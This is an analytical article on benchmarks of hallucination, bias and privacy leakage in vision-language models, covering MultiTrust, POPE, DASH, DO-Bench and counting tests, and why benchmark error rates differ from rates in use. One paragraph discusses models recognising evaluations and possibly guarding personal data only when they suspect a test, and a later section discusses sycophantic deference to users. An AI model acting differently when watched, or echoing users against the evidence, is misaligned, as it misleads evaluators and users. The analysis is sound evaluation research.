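Accuracy at locating objects ranged from 0% to 72% and averaged 24% across the 20 models that attempted the task; GPT-4 Vision declined it. The two best models, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen-VL-Plus, belong to a family trained on higher-resolution images and fine-grained descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues credit this training for their lead. LLaVA-NeXT answered 82% of the object questions correctly but located only 6% of objects, probably because it had never learned to express a position as accurate coordinates rather than because it failed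 to see the objects.

So failing to locate an object counts as a failure of truthfulness on this benchmark, though most people would not call it a hallucination. The same is true of several other tasks in the aspect, including algebra, computer code and translation from Chinese. The figures for the order of events are even less informative than they appear. There were 40 yes-or-no questions, so 52.5% is 21 right answers and 47.5% is 19, about what random guessing would achieve.

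Zhang and colleagues give no error bars because they ran the models deterministically, but the results still depend on which photographs were chosen. With 250 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and the true margin is probably wider because each photograph supplied five questions. Gemini Pro's 8% at locating objects is four out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 19%. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap between recognising and locating objects, but it could change the order of models that are a few points apart.

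### Are more capable models more trustworthy?

Zhang and colleagues compared their trustworthiness results with scores on MMBench and MME, two benchmarks of general ability with images. The correlation between capability and trustworthiness was 0.60 in MultiTrust and 0.69 in MultiTrust-X. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relation with capability accounts for 36% and 48% of the variance in trustworthiness, leaving more than half unexplained in each case.

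The rise from 0.60 to 0.69 is not good evidence that the link is getting stronger. The first figure appears to be a correlation between rankings and the second a correlation between scores, and the second covers nine more models. Both estimates are also imprecise. If the 30 models were independent draws from a larger population, the 95% interval around 0.69 would run from about 0.44 to 0.84.

The models are far from independent. Six of the original 21 belong to the LLaVA family and combine the same image encoder, CLIP ViT-L, with a version of the same language model, Vicuna. Ten of the 17 open models use that encoder. Five of the six LLaVA models have overall scores between 48.5 and 52.1, so including them is almost like counting one model five times. If the 30 models carry as much information as 15 unrelated ones, which is only a guess, the interval widens to between 0.27 and 0.89. The data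 would still support a positive relation, but its strength would be highly uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose related models, because comparing models that differ in one component can show what that component does. But a failure shared by most of the open models may only come from a popular encoder that they have in common.

A correlation across existing models also doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one model more capable. Newer models in the sample tend to have both better vision and more safety training. Either could raise the trustworthiness score, and greater capability directly improves scores on the accuracy tasks.

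### Do hallucination, bias and leakage go together?

In MultiTrust-X, scores for truthfulness, toxicity and privacy awareness tend to rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that all three depend on perceiving the image accurately. This is plausible, since a model has to recognise a letter before it can tell that the letter is private. Most other pairs of sub-aspects are only weakly correlated.

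In the published scores for the 17 open models in the original benchmark, inherent truthfulness and resistance to privacy leakage have a correlation below 0.1. MiniGPT-4-L2, which nearly always answered "yes", scored 48 on truthfulness and 70 on resistance to leakage, while InternLM-XC2 scored 62 and 35. Adding the four proprietary models raises the correlation to between 0.4 and 0.5, but most of that rise comes from GPT-4 Vision and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose developers had worked on both hallucination and leakage.

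Even within one aspect, a model's results can differ from test to test, so a single verdict of "fair" or "private" would hide most of the variation. The two fairness scores, one for stereotypes and one for bias and preference, have a correlation of about 0.38 across the 21 models. Gemini 1.0 Pro came fifth on stereotypes and last on bias and preference. On privacy, it scored 70 for awareness and 36 for leakage.

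Research on video has found similar results with newer models. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models, five of them commercial, on 30 tasks covering the same five aspects. Their benchmark, Trust-videoLLMs, adds problems that don't arise with still images, such as following the order of events or coping with missing frames. One of the tasks measures hallucination directly.

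Claude 4 Sonnet came first overall, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1.5. Wang and colleagues also publish each model's rank in every sub-aspect, and there the order changes completely:

| Rank among 23 models | Understanding sequences, including hallucination | Bias learned from data | Avoiding disclosure and inference of personal data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
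| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 21 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 3 | 23 | 12 | 15 |

Claude 4 Sonnet led overall without leading in any of these three columns. Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between hallucination and bias is about −0.02, and between hallucination and handling of personal data about 0.08. With so few models, these figures are still compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4, so they rule out a strong link but not a moderate one. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between models, so two models 12 places apart might differ by only a few points. Even so, a model's hallucination rank in this group was almost no help in predicting its bias or its handling of personal data.

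Model size doesn't reliably predict overall rank either. Four of the 23 models have about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and two of them ranked above it and two below. Wang and colleagues put more weight on design and training. *VMDT* (2025), another video benchmark, does find trends with size, but it relied on assumed sizes for the closed models, whose developers don't publish them.

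All of these correlations compare models rather than individual requests. A model that often hallucinates and often leaks private information might do both in the same answer, or never do so. MultiTrust can't show which, because it uses different images and questions for different tasks. To find out, a tester would have to check each answer for all three failures, as in the example of the photograph of the woman at her desk.

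### Why a benchmark rate is not the rate in use

These failures are widespread across models, at least those of 2023 and 2024. Each of the 21 models tested made errors about which objects were present, and most disclosed personal data when asked to read it from an image. The benchmark provides hardly any evidence about how often the failures occur in ordinary use, because its designers looked for inputs on which models fail.

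The difference can be large. If w_k is the share of requests of kind k, and e_k is the model's error rate on that kind, then

prevalence = Σ w_k × e_k

Suppose a model wrongly reports a plausible but absent object 20% of the time when asked about one, and errs on 1% of other questions. On a benchmark where 60% of the questions are about such objects, its error rate is 12.4%. If those questions make up 2% of what users ask, its error rate in use is 1.4%. The difference comes entirely from the mix of questions. A benchmark of sharp, well-lit photographs may instead understate the error rate for a blind user whose pictures are blurred or cut off the object in question.

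Models do seem to perform much better at ordinary description than on the benchmarks. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, on 200 images. Half came from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and half were film stills showing complicated social situations, such as people fleeing a fire while one woman looks back. For each image, 20 people wrote descriptions, and another 50 voted on the best ones.

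The four older captioning systems fairly often described objects that weren't in the image, especially with the film stills. One caption included a nonexistent frisbee. The five multimodal language models made very few such errors on either set, and the 2023 version of Gemini made none. Their descriptions were close in meaning to the best human ones. The models did about as well on a further 100 images that had never been online, so their performance on the film stills doesn't seem to result from having been trained on them.

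That is real progress and a useful corrective to the benchmark numbers, but three features of the experiment limit what it shows. First, Murlidaran and Eckstein asked the newer models for one sentence and told them to leave out objects that didn't help to explain the scene, so the models had little reason to mention incidental objects such as a coffee mug, whether or not they were there. Second, they counted an object as hallucinated only if the model had not mistaken something else for it. When Gemini mistook a wall lamp for a gun, they counted a recognition error, although the description would have misled a reader just as much. Recognition errors had also become rare. Third, they used only 200 images, so even if the models had hallucinated nothing, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

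A low error rate per statement matters more in a long answer. If each statement in a description has a 1% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a description with 20 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one invention. Two studies of the same model could therefore correctly report rates of 1% and 18% if one counts statements and the other counts descriptions.

The same effect appears in figures for OpenAI's models. The news site Aigazine reports some of these figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its tests of the model. OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, so the test comes closer to measuring prevalence than anything in MultiTrust. An AI grader with web access checked the answers.

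| Model (Thinking version) | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

For GPT-5.2, the second rate is about seven times the first. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so progress between versions wasn't steady. These rates measure factual errors in general conversation. They shouldn't be read as rates of visual hallucination, because a grader that checks claims against the web would not detect a mug that the model invented when describing a user's photograph.

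Newer models continue to improve on some measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but this comparison doesn't show how often users will encounter hallucinations. A model that rarely fails on everyday requests may also fail often on other kinds. GPT-5.4, released after the newest models in the decade study, still failed on most of the tightest spirals in the test by Hong and colleagues.

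More realistic test questions may not be enough to close the gap between test and use. The card for Sonnet 5 also reports that the model says much more often than earlier ones that it may be taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish. Whether this awareness affects how models describe photographs is a separate question. But if a model is more careful with personal data when it suspects a test, testers will measure a lower leakage rate than users experience, however ordinary the photographs are.

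## Do hallucinations cluster on particular images and objects?

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the objects that vision-language models hallucinate. They asked models to describe photographs from MS-COCO, in which annotators had marked every object from 80 common classes, and counted the objects that the models mentioned but the annotators had not marked.

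How often a model mentioned an absent object depended heavily on the prompt. LLaVA did so in 33% of its answers to "Generate a short caption of the image" and in 63% of its answers to "Provide a brief description of the given image". Which objects the models invented was more regular. In four models, the ten most frequent classes in MS-COCO made up 42% to 55% of the invented objects, whereas an even spread over all 80 classes would give about 12%. In photographs of dining tables, the ten classes that most often accompany a dining table made up 56% to 66% of the invented objects.

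### POPE: frequent objects and familiar company

Because the captions were so sensitive to wording, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of yes-or-no questions called POPE. It has 500 photographs with six questions each, such as "Is there a car in the image?". Three questions concern objects that are present and three concern absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three lists:

- random: any class that the annotators did not mark in the photograph;
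- popular: the most frequent classes in the dataset that are missing from the photograph;
- adversarial: the missing classes that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph, such as a mouse where there is a laptop and a keyboard.

The first results revealed little about clustering, because the models of 2023 answered "yes" to nearly every question. On the random questions, LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and mPLUG-Owl 96%, although "yes" was right only half the time. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) measures this tendency separately in a successor benchmark, POPEv2, by subtracting 50 from the percentage of "yes" answers.

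Later models are much better at telling present objects from absent ones, and their errors show the pattern clearly. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested 17 open models on all three lists and had two people re-examine every photograph and correct the labels. The averages below are calculated from their published counts.

| False positives, as a share of questions about absent objects | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
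|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models, original labels | 2.8% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Average of 17 models, corrected labels | 4.8% | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B, corrected labels | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, corrected labels | 11.0% | 20.5% | 31.0% |

All 17 models give more false positives on the popular questions than on the random ones, and still more on the adversarial ones, with either set of labels. This holds even though the models differ greatly in how often they fail.

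The corrections still matter because some apparent hallucinations were correct answers, and these were most common in the adversarial questions, where the hypothesis predicted hallucinations. Among questions with the official answer "no", the object was actually visible in 0.3% of the random ones and 2.2% of the adversarial ones, and another 1.3% and 7.3%, respectively, were ambiguous. An object that usually appears in a scene is more likely to be there unnoticed, as when a person is behind glass.

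Mistakes were even more common among questions with the official answer "yes", which was wrong for 9.3% of them and ambiguous for 13.8%. Many mistakes involved look-alikes, such as a scooter that an annotator had marked as a motorcycle. Correcting them moved about 140 difficult questions into the "no" group of all three lists, which is why the error rate on the random list went up. The ratio of adversarial to random errors fell from about five to just under three. Rankings also changed, and InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth on the benchmark's main score.

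For the best current systems, wrong answers on the original POPE now reflect annotation errors about as much as model errors. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a system that answers a question after a single look at the image if it rates the answer as reliable. On POPE, 234 of these quick answers counted as wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 concerned ambiguous cases, and 56 were clear errors.

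### Missing an object and inventing one

One experiment seems to contradict POPE, which found that models hallucinate frequent objects more. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) drew red boxes around five objects in a photograph and asked models to name each one from a list of 50 classes. The models made fewer errors on classes that are frequent in training data.

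The two experiments count different errors. In the 2024 test every box contains something, and the model errs by giving the object the wrong name. POPE's false positives are errors about something that isn't there. A model with a strong prior can do well on frequent objects in the first test and badly in the second. Roughly, a model naming an unclear object c should pick the class with the highest value of

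log p(image | c) + log p(c)

where the first term measures how well the image fits the class and the second is the prior. Increasing the prior for forks makes the model recognise more real forks, and also makes it see more forks that are really something else.

Whether hallucinations appear to cluster on rare or frequent objects can depend on whether researchers group errors by the true object or by the model's answer. If a model is shown 100 blurred kitchen tools, 90 forks and 10 whisks, and answers "fork" every time, it makes ten errors. In each one, the true object is a whisk, which is rare, and the hallucinated object is a fork, which is frequent. One researcher could therefore correctly report that the model never fails on frequent objects, and another that it hallucinates only frequent objects.

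Chen and colleagues' data support this explanation. When LLaVA-13B, the model they analysed, named an object wrongly, it tended to name a frequent class. If their result contradicted POPE, the wrong names should have leaned towards rare classes. This pattern is good evidence that the two findings are compatible, although it comes from a single model and uses frequency in MS-COCO as a stand-in for frequency in training.

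Their errors also clustered by which other objects the question asked about. On photographs outside the training sets, GPT-4o named 80% of objects correctly when all five objects in the question belonged to one class and 54% when all five belonged to different classes. When asked about four objects of one class and then a fifth of another, the LLaVA models almost always gave the fifth the name of the first four, even though they could identify about 23% of such objects when asked about them alone. A tester who looks only at properties of the photograph would miss this pattern.

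### How DASH searches for clusters

POPE can reveal only the patterns that its designers built into the three lists, and it covers just 80 object classes and 500 photographs. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) replaces the lists with an automatic search of the web. It looks for groups of similar photographs that contain no leopard, for example, but for which a model answers "yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" The search covered 380 object classes and was run on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one with Vicuna as its language backbone and the other with Mistral.

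The search begins with 50 queries for each object, in one of two forms. In the text version, a language model writes short descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. For a hummingbird, one description is of a bird feeder hanging in a garden. These queries reflect the language model's predictions of what will be misleading, and they are the same for every vision-language model tested.

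In the optimised version, an image generator turns each description into a picture, and the software then adjusts the generator's inputs over 25 steps to make the picture more misleading. Let C stand for those inputs and q(C) for the resulting picture. The software minimises the sum of two losses:

L_vlm(C) = −log p_vlm("Yes" | q(C), question)

L_det(C) = −log(1 − p_det(object | q(C)))

L_vlm is small when the vision-language model gives "Yes" a high probability, and L_det is small when a separate object detector finds no sign of the object. Without L_det, the easiest way to get a "Yes" would be to generate an image that does contain the object, such as a leopard.

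In one run, the object was a pill bottle and the starting picture showed slippers beside furniture. LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna gave "Yes" a probability of 0.21, so L_vlm was about 1.56. After the adjustments, the probability rose to 0.87 and L_vlm fell to about 0.14, while the detector's confidence that the picture contained a pill bottle stayed at zero.

The generated pictures serve only as search queries, because a model might fail on artificial images but handle real ones well. For each query, the software retrieves the 20 most similar images from ReLAION-5B, a web-scale collection, which gives 1,000 candidates per object. It drops every image in which the detector's confidence exceeds 0.1, a strict threshold that discards many usable images to exclude the object as far as possible. Of the rest, it keeps the images for which the vision-language model answers "yes".

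A single image of this kind could be an isolated accident, so for each one the software retrieves 50 similar images, removes near-duplicates, and runs the detector and the model on the rest. The same product photograph may appear on hundreds of websites, and counting every copy would make one mistake look like a cluster. Finally, the software merges groups of similar images into clusters.

### What the search found

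Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. These totals add up the results for three models and two kinds of query, so some patterns count more than once. Both kinds of query led to natural waterfalls for the object "dam", for example. A typical search found between 5 and 12 clusters per object, with 40 to 60 images in each.

Some clusters are easy to understand. PaliGemma hallucinated a ptarmigan, a bird of cold uplands, in pictures of bare mountainsides. Augustin and colleagues checked a number of these pictures and found that the mountains had unrelated names, so the model was not recognising one of the several mountains called Ptarmigan Peak in those cases.

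Other clusters are much harder to foresee. PaliGemma also reported leopards in pictures of beads. Leopard-patterned beads may have linked the two in the training data, but these pictures showed other kinds of beads. The optimised queries led to many such cases and produced more images than the text queries for all three models.

The search also turned up more errors for rare objects than for common ones. For the rarest classes, it found an average of 506 images per object in PaliGemma, and the two LLaVA-NeXT models showed the same trend. POPE, which also counts false positives, found more errors for frequent objects, but all of its 80 classes are fairly common, and the frequent ones, such as people and chairs, are plausible in almost any photograph. A model asked about a ptarmigan may be poor at recognizing one, and so accept anything from the right surroundings. In a free description, the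 same model would probably never mention a ptarmigan. Whether rare or frequent objects are more likely to be hallucinated therefore depends on whether the user or the model brings up the object.

The published counts include only images that a model got wrong. A cluster of 50 bead pictures shows that the leopard error recurs, but not whether the model fails on most bead pictures or only a small minority.

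### Are the clusters real?

If the detector had missed the objects, many of these "hallucinations" would be correct answers. Augustin and colleagues checked ten random images for each of the 380 classes, all from DASH's optimised search on PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them and 7.8% were ambiguous, so about 87% were clear errors. They also checked PaliGemma's 137 apparent false positives on POPE. The object was present in 25.5% of these and 22.6% were ambiguous, so about 52% were clear errors.

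Most of the remaining mistakes in DASH came from a few classes that the detector handled badly. For example, it did not count trucks or vans as cars, and it overlooked cartoon mice. A cluster of apparent hallucinations for one of those classes may therefore consist largely of correct answers, even though the overall error rate is low.

Most of the failures persist when the question is reworded. Augustin and colleagues asked the models about the same images again using 11 wordings, such as "Does this image contain a leopard?". LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna still answered "yes" for 82% of the images on average, and the Mistral version for 79%. The Vicuna version gave false positives on only 4% of POPE's random questions, so it doesn't say "yes" to everything.

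PaliGemma averaged 72%, with much more variation. Its developers had trained it on the question "Is [object] in the image?", and with that wording it answered "yes" for only 31% of the images. With "Does this image have a [object]?" it answered "yes" for more than 85%. The training seems to have made PaliGemma less likely to answer "yes" to the familiar wording without improving its ability to recognize leopards. A benchmark that used that wording would have missed most of these errors.

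### DASH-B, and why it can't give a prevalence

Augustin and colleagues turned part of their collection into a benchmark, DASH-B. They took images that had fooled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, two models that were otherwise hard to fool, and had two people confirm that the object was absent. This gave 1,341 images for 70 objects, and they added a similar number of photographs that do contain the objects.

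| Correct "no" answers | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| Average of the three | 96.0% | 48.6% |

GPT-4o-mini did much better, correctly rejecting 77% of the DASH-B images. All four models recognised at least 90% of the objects that were present.

These results do not show that the open models hallucinate half the time. Suppose a model reports a leopard in one of every 100,000 photographs that contain no leopard. A collection of five billion such photographs would then yield about 50,000 failures, and a good search could gather 1,000 of them into a benchmark. The same search could also gather 1,000 failures if the error were a hundred times more common. The model would fail on the whole benchmark in both cases, so we could not tell the two error rates apart from its score.

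Augustin and colleagues chose the 1,341 images in DASH-B because Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B got them wrong, so those two models would fail on every one. The other models' scores measure how often a model fails on images that those two got wrong, not how common hallucinations are overall. Choosing images this way may also put related models at a disadvantage. In addition, the questions in DASH-B and POPE are not a sample of what users ask. Few people would ask, for example, whether an image of a string of beads contains a leopard.

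### Do newer models still fail on them?

The DASH-B scores published in 2026 seem to cover only models from 2025 or earlier. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall accuracy of 74.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 58.0% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, where always answering "yes" would score about 50%. The leaderboard site Wizwand's *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH* lists 68.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5 and only 55.8% for the 14-billion version. All four scores are below the 86.3% that GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, scored in the original experiment. Since the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these, they may well have stopped making most of the errors in DASH-B, but that remains to be measured.

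Other tests show that newer models' errors still cluster predictably, though often in more complicated cases. Xiao and colleagues gave InternVL-3.5-14B increasingly detailed questions whose correct answer was always "no". The simplest questions were about one absent object, while the most detailed described several features of the photograph correctly and one incorrectly. On one set of photographs, accuracy fell from about 80% on the simplest questions to about 20% on the most detailed. The model seems more likely to accept a false detail when more of the question is true.

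Gemini 2.5 Flash also answered pairs of multiple-choice questions, one with a true description and one with a false detail. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both questions right, which random guessing achieves 4% of the time. On the same photographs, the model got 58% to 78% of the pairs right. It scored lowest on questions that took the false detail for granted, such as asking what stands beside the red chair when the chair is blue.

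Comparing several photographs is harder still. On *What's in Common?*, a benchmark for identifying what different scenes share, the best model scored 35% overall and 1% on the most complex scenes. Models hallucinated more when a scene contained similar objects, which fits the pattern in POPE's results for far weaker models.

### Which patterns do models share?

Augustin and colleagues showed the images in the DASH clusters to other models to see how often they caused the same errors. The average transfer rate ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL-11B to 60% for a model from the Prismatic family. If the models' errors were unrelated, each rate should be close to the second model's ordinary false positive rate, which for most models is a few per cent on POPE's random questions. The comparison is rough because the photographs and objects differ, but 60% is far too high to be a coincidence, though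 the lowest rates are weaker evidence that the errors are related.

Transfer also depends on how readily the second model answers "yes". Images that fooled the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT also fooled the Vicuna version about two thirds of the time, but only 33% to 39% of the images that fooled the Vicuna version also fooled the Mistral version. Matched comparisons are needed to determine how much of such differences comes from the backbone, the vision encoder or model size.

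In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that several models share. They took photographs from MS-COCO and covered one object, such as the sink in a bathroom, repeating the process until a detector could no longer find it. Then they had each model describe the altered picture ten times with random sampling, and kept the picture if at least five descriptions mentioned the covered object. An error that occurred at random in one description out of ten would pass this filter in only about one picture in 600, so the errors in the remaining pictures are stable.

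The Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark (MOH) consists of about 800 pictures that passed the filter for every model in a group including several Qwen models and LLaVA-1.5. The invented objects are typical of their surroundings, such as sinks in bathrooms, boats at the waterfront and trains on railway tracks. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the covered object in 69% of its descriptions, but a high figure was guaranteed because LLaVA-1.5 was used to select the pictures. Its answers to a direct question are more informative. When asked whether the object was visible, it wrongly answered "yes" for 52% of the pictures, so it often answered "no" about objects that it mentioned in its descriptions.

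MOH probably overstates the error. A covered patch on a railway track suggests that something was there, and a person might also guess a train. Claiming to see the train is still a mistake, but a model might not make it when given an ordinary photograph of an empty track. Yang, Guo and colleagues also kept only the pictures that fooled every model, so we can't tell from their benchmark what share of each model's errors is common to all of them.

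Hu, Tu and Sang (2024), in *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, found that two models tended to invent different objects. They had MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl describe 2,000 photographs and listed the objects each invented most often. MiniGPT-4 mostly added clouds and sky, and mPLUG-Owl mostly added people and cars. The two top-ten lists shared only one object. Hu and colleagues call this "hallucination specificity" and argue that developers should fit their remedies to each model.

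Their own figures suggest a more mixed result. The two top-20 lists share nine objects, which is a lot given that a model can name hundreds. For photographs of kitchens, the top-five lists share two objects and the top-ten lists share three, so the models resemble each other somewhat more when the scene is the same. The lists also pool all the photographs, so two models with identical lists might still have invented the objects in different pictures. Finding out whether models fail on the same pictures requires comparing them picture by picture, as the transfer test in DASH does.

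*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models on questions about several images at once and reports distinct patterns of failure even in strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Strange associations, such as leopards and beads, are nearly as widely shared among models as obvious ones, such as a sink in a bathroom. DASH allows a partial test of this, because its text queries target associations that are plausible according to a language model, while its optimised queries target the weaknesses of one particular model. These results could be reconciled if models shared the obvious associations and differed in the strange ones, in which case images from the text queries should cause errors in other models more often. They did in 22 of the 24 comparisons that Augustin and colleagues published, but by an average of only about four percentage points. How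 strange an association looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how many models will make it.

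## Why does a model assert what the image does not show?

Finding a cluster of failures, such as the bead pictures that led to leopards, doesn't explain what causes them. The coffee mug that a model added to its description of the desk photograph could have several causes. A dark patch beside the laptop may have looked like a mug at low resolution. Even if the image clearly showed no mug, the model may have added one because desks in the training data usually had mugs on them. If the mug came at the end of a long description, the earlier words may have made "mug" a likely next word. Training may also have favoured a guess over "I can't tell".

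A tester can distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Candidate cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Weak visual evidence | The error disappears when the tester crops or enlarges the relevant part of the image |
| Strong prior | The wrong answer is the one that would usually be right |
| Evidence encoded but not used | A separate classifier can read the right answer from the model's internal numbers while the model answers wrongly |
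| Drift as the answer lengthens | The error depends on the text already written, and goes away when the model is asked about the object first |
| Training that rewards guessing | The model abstains instead when a wrong answer carries a stated cost |

The causes can combine. A prior has the most influence when the visual evidence is weak or the model does not use it, so a single error may fit two or three rows of the table.

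### Closer views and misleading users

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the visual evidence and the pressure towards a wrong answer separately. They used an image generator to make 124 ordinary indoor and outdoor scenes, each with one out-of-place object (the A-object) set off-centre among other things. They also edited out an object one would expect to find there (the B-object). In a kitchen, for example, the A-object might be a trumpet among the saucepans and the B-object a missing kettle. Five annotators checked every image.

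Each scene provides ten yes-or-no questions, 1,240 in all:

- four about the A-object in the full picture, one with no misleading text and three in which the user first says "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that the object isn't there;
- four about the B-object in the full picture, where the misleading claim is that the object is there;
- two about the A-object with no misleading text but a closer view, either of the object with its immediate neighbours ("Cluster") or of the object alone ("Crop").

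Wang and colleagues summarise the answers in two scores. The first uses only the closer views, where FN is the percentage of A-objects that the model denies:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − ½ (FN_Cluster + FN_Crop)

The second uses the full pictures. Let e₀ to e₃ be the model's error rates at the four levels of misleading text. The area under the curve that joins them, scaled so that 1 means an error every time, is

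AUC = (½e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + ½e₃) / 3

and the score averages this area over the two kinds of object:

PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − ½ (AUC_A + AUC_B))

Suppose a model denies the A-object in 20% of scenes when the user makes no claim, and in 30%, 50% and 60% as the user sounds more certain. AUC_A is then (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.4. If the model also wrongly reports the B-object in 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% of scenes, AUC_B is 0.2 and PriorRobust is 70. If it misses 14% of the A-objects in the Cluster view and 6% in the Crop view, PerceptionAbility is 90.

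A model that ignored the user but got 30% of the questions wrong at every level would also have a PriorRobust of 70, so the score mixes susceptibility to the text with ordinary error. A model that always answered "yes", or always answered "no", would score 50. A model that answered perfectly when the user made no claim, and otherwise repeated whatever the user said, would score about 17.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
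|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6 | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.1 | 89.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

Fifteen of the 17 models have a PerceptionAbility between 78 and 93, while PriorRobust runs from 8 to 91. Most models can recognise the trumpet when it fills the picture, but they differ far more in whether they keep that answer when the text pushes against it. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of clear visual evidence but are not reliably better at resisting the text. Their scores for Qwen2.5-VL fit the opposite conclusion, with PerceptionAbility falling by eight points from the smallest version to the largest and PriorRobust rising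 by eight.

Wang and colleagues tested four sizes of InternVL2.5 on every combination of view and misleading text. Closer views reduced denials however certain the user sounded, and more certain users increased denials in every view. The two effects seem roughly independent, so neither weak visual evidence nor suggestion alone explains all the errors.

The two scores also don't show whether a model tends to report absent objects or deny present ones. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.2 wrongly reported about 4% of the absent objects, Claude Opus 4.6 about 8% and Gemini 3 Flash about 19%, although Gemini does best on both scores. GPT-5.2 and Claude mostly erred by denying objects that were there. Gemini's figures are hard to reconcile, because a steady false positive rate of 19% would by itself limit PriorRobust to about 90. The closed models also seem to have answered a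 slightly different mix of questions from most of the open ones, so small gaps between models in the table mean little.

A more basic difficulty is that the "prior" in PriorRobust is something the user says. Training that rewarded agreement may lead a model to defer to a user who claims to be certain, a tendency called sycophancy. InstructBLIP scores 8.4, lower than a model that merely echoes the user. Every misleading claim in DO-Bench also matches what one would expect from the scene, so the benchmark can't separate deference to the user from expectations about the scene. One test would be to tell the model that there is a trumpet in a kitchen that has none. If this caused as many errors as the same claim about a missing kettle, deference would be the better explanation.

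Deference alone doesn't explain every model's errors, though. Qwen2.5-VL-7B denied 56% of the objects that were present but accepted only about 2% of those that were absent. A model that simply agreed with users would make both mistakes. The wording of the misleading sentences also matters. With a different set, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's PriorRobust rose from 62 to 73, although the ranking of models changed little. A smaller test with 50 real photographs showed the same trends as the generated scenes.

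### Counting the legs of a three-legged bird

Testers can remove the user's influence by asking a neutral question about a picture that contradicts the prior. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one element of familiar things, such as adding a leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to count. All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and on animals with an extra leg it was 2%. About 76% of all their answers about the altered pictures would have been correct for the familiar version.

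These errors have a consistent direction, as a strong prior would predict, but the prior isn't the only problem. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background of the pictures, the share of answers that followed the prior fell from 76% to 35%, while accuracy rose only from 17% to 38%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. So about half of the answers that stopped following the prior were still wrong, as when a model no longer assumed that an animal had four legs but failed to count the five in the picture.

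*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger test that makes the counting easier by keeping most of the numbers small. It has 554 pairs of images that differ in one feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Humans scored 98.9% and 97.5%, based on a majority vote of 25 people who each saw the image for a few seconds. A single person would probably do a little worse.

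Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the normal images, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, while Gemma-4-31B, an open model, got 64.6% of them right. A high score on normal images can't show whether a model is counting or remembering, because both give the same answer there.

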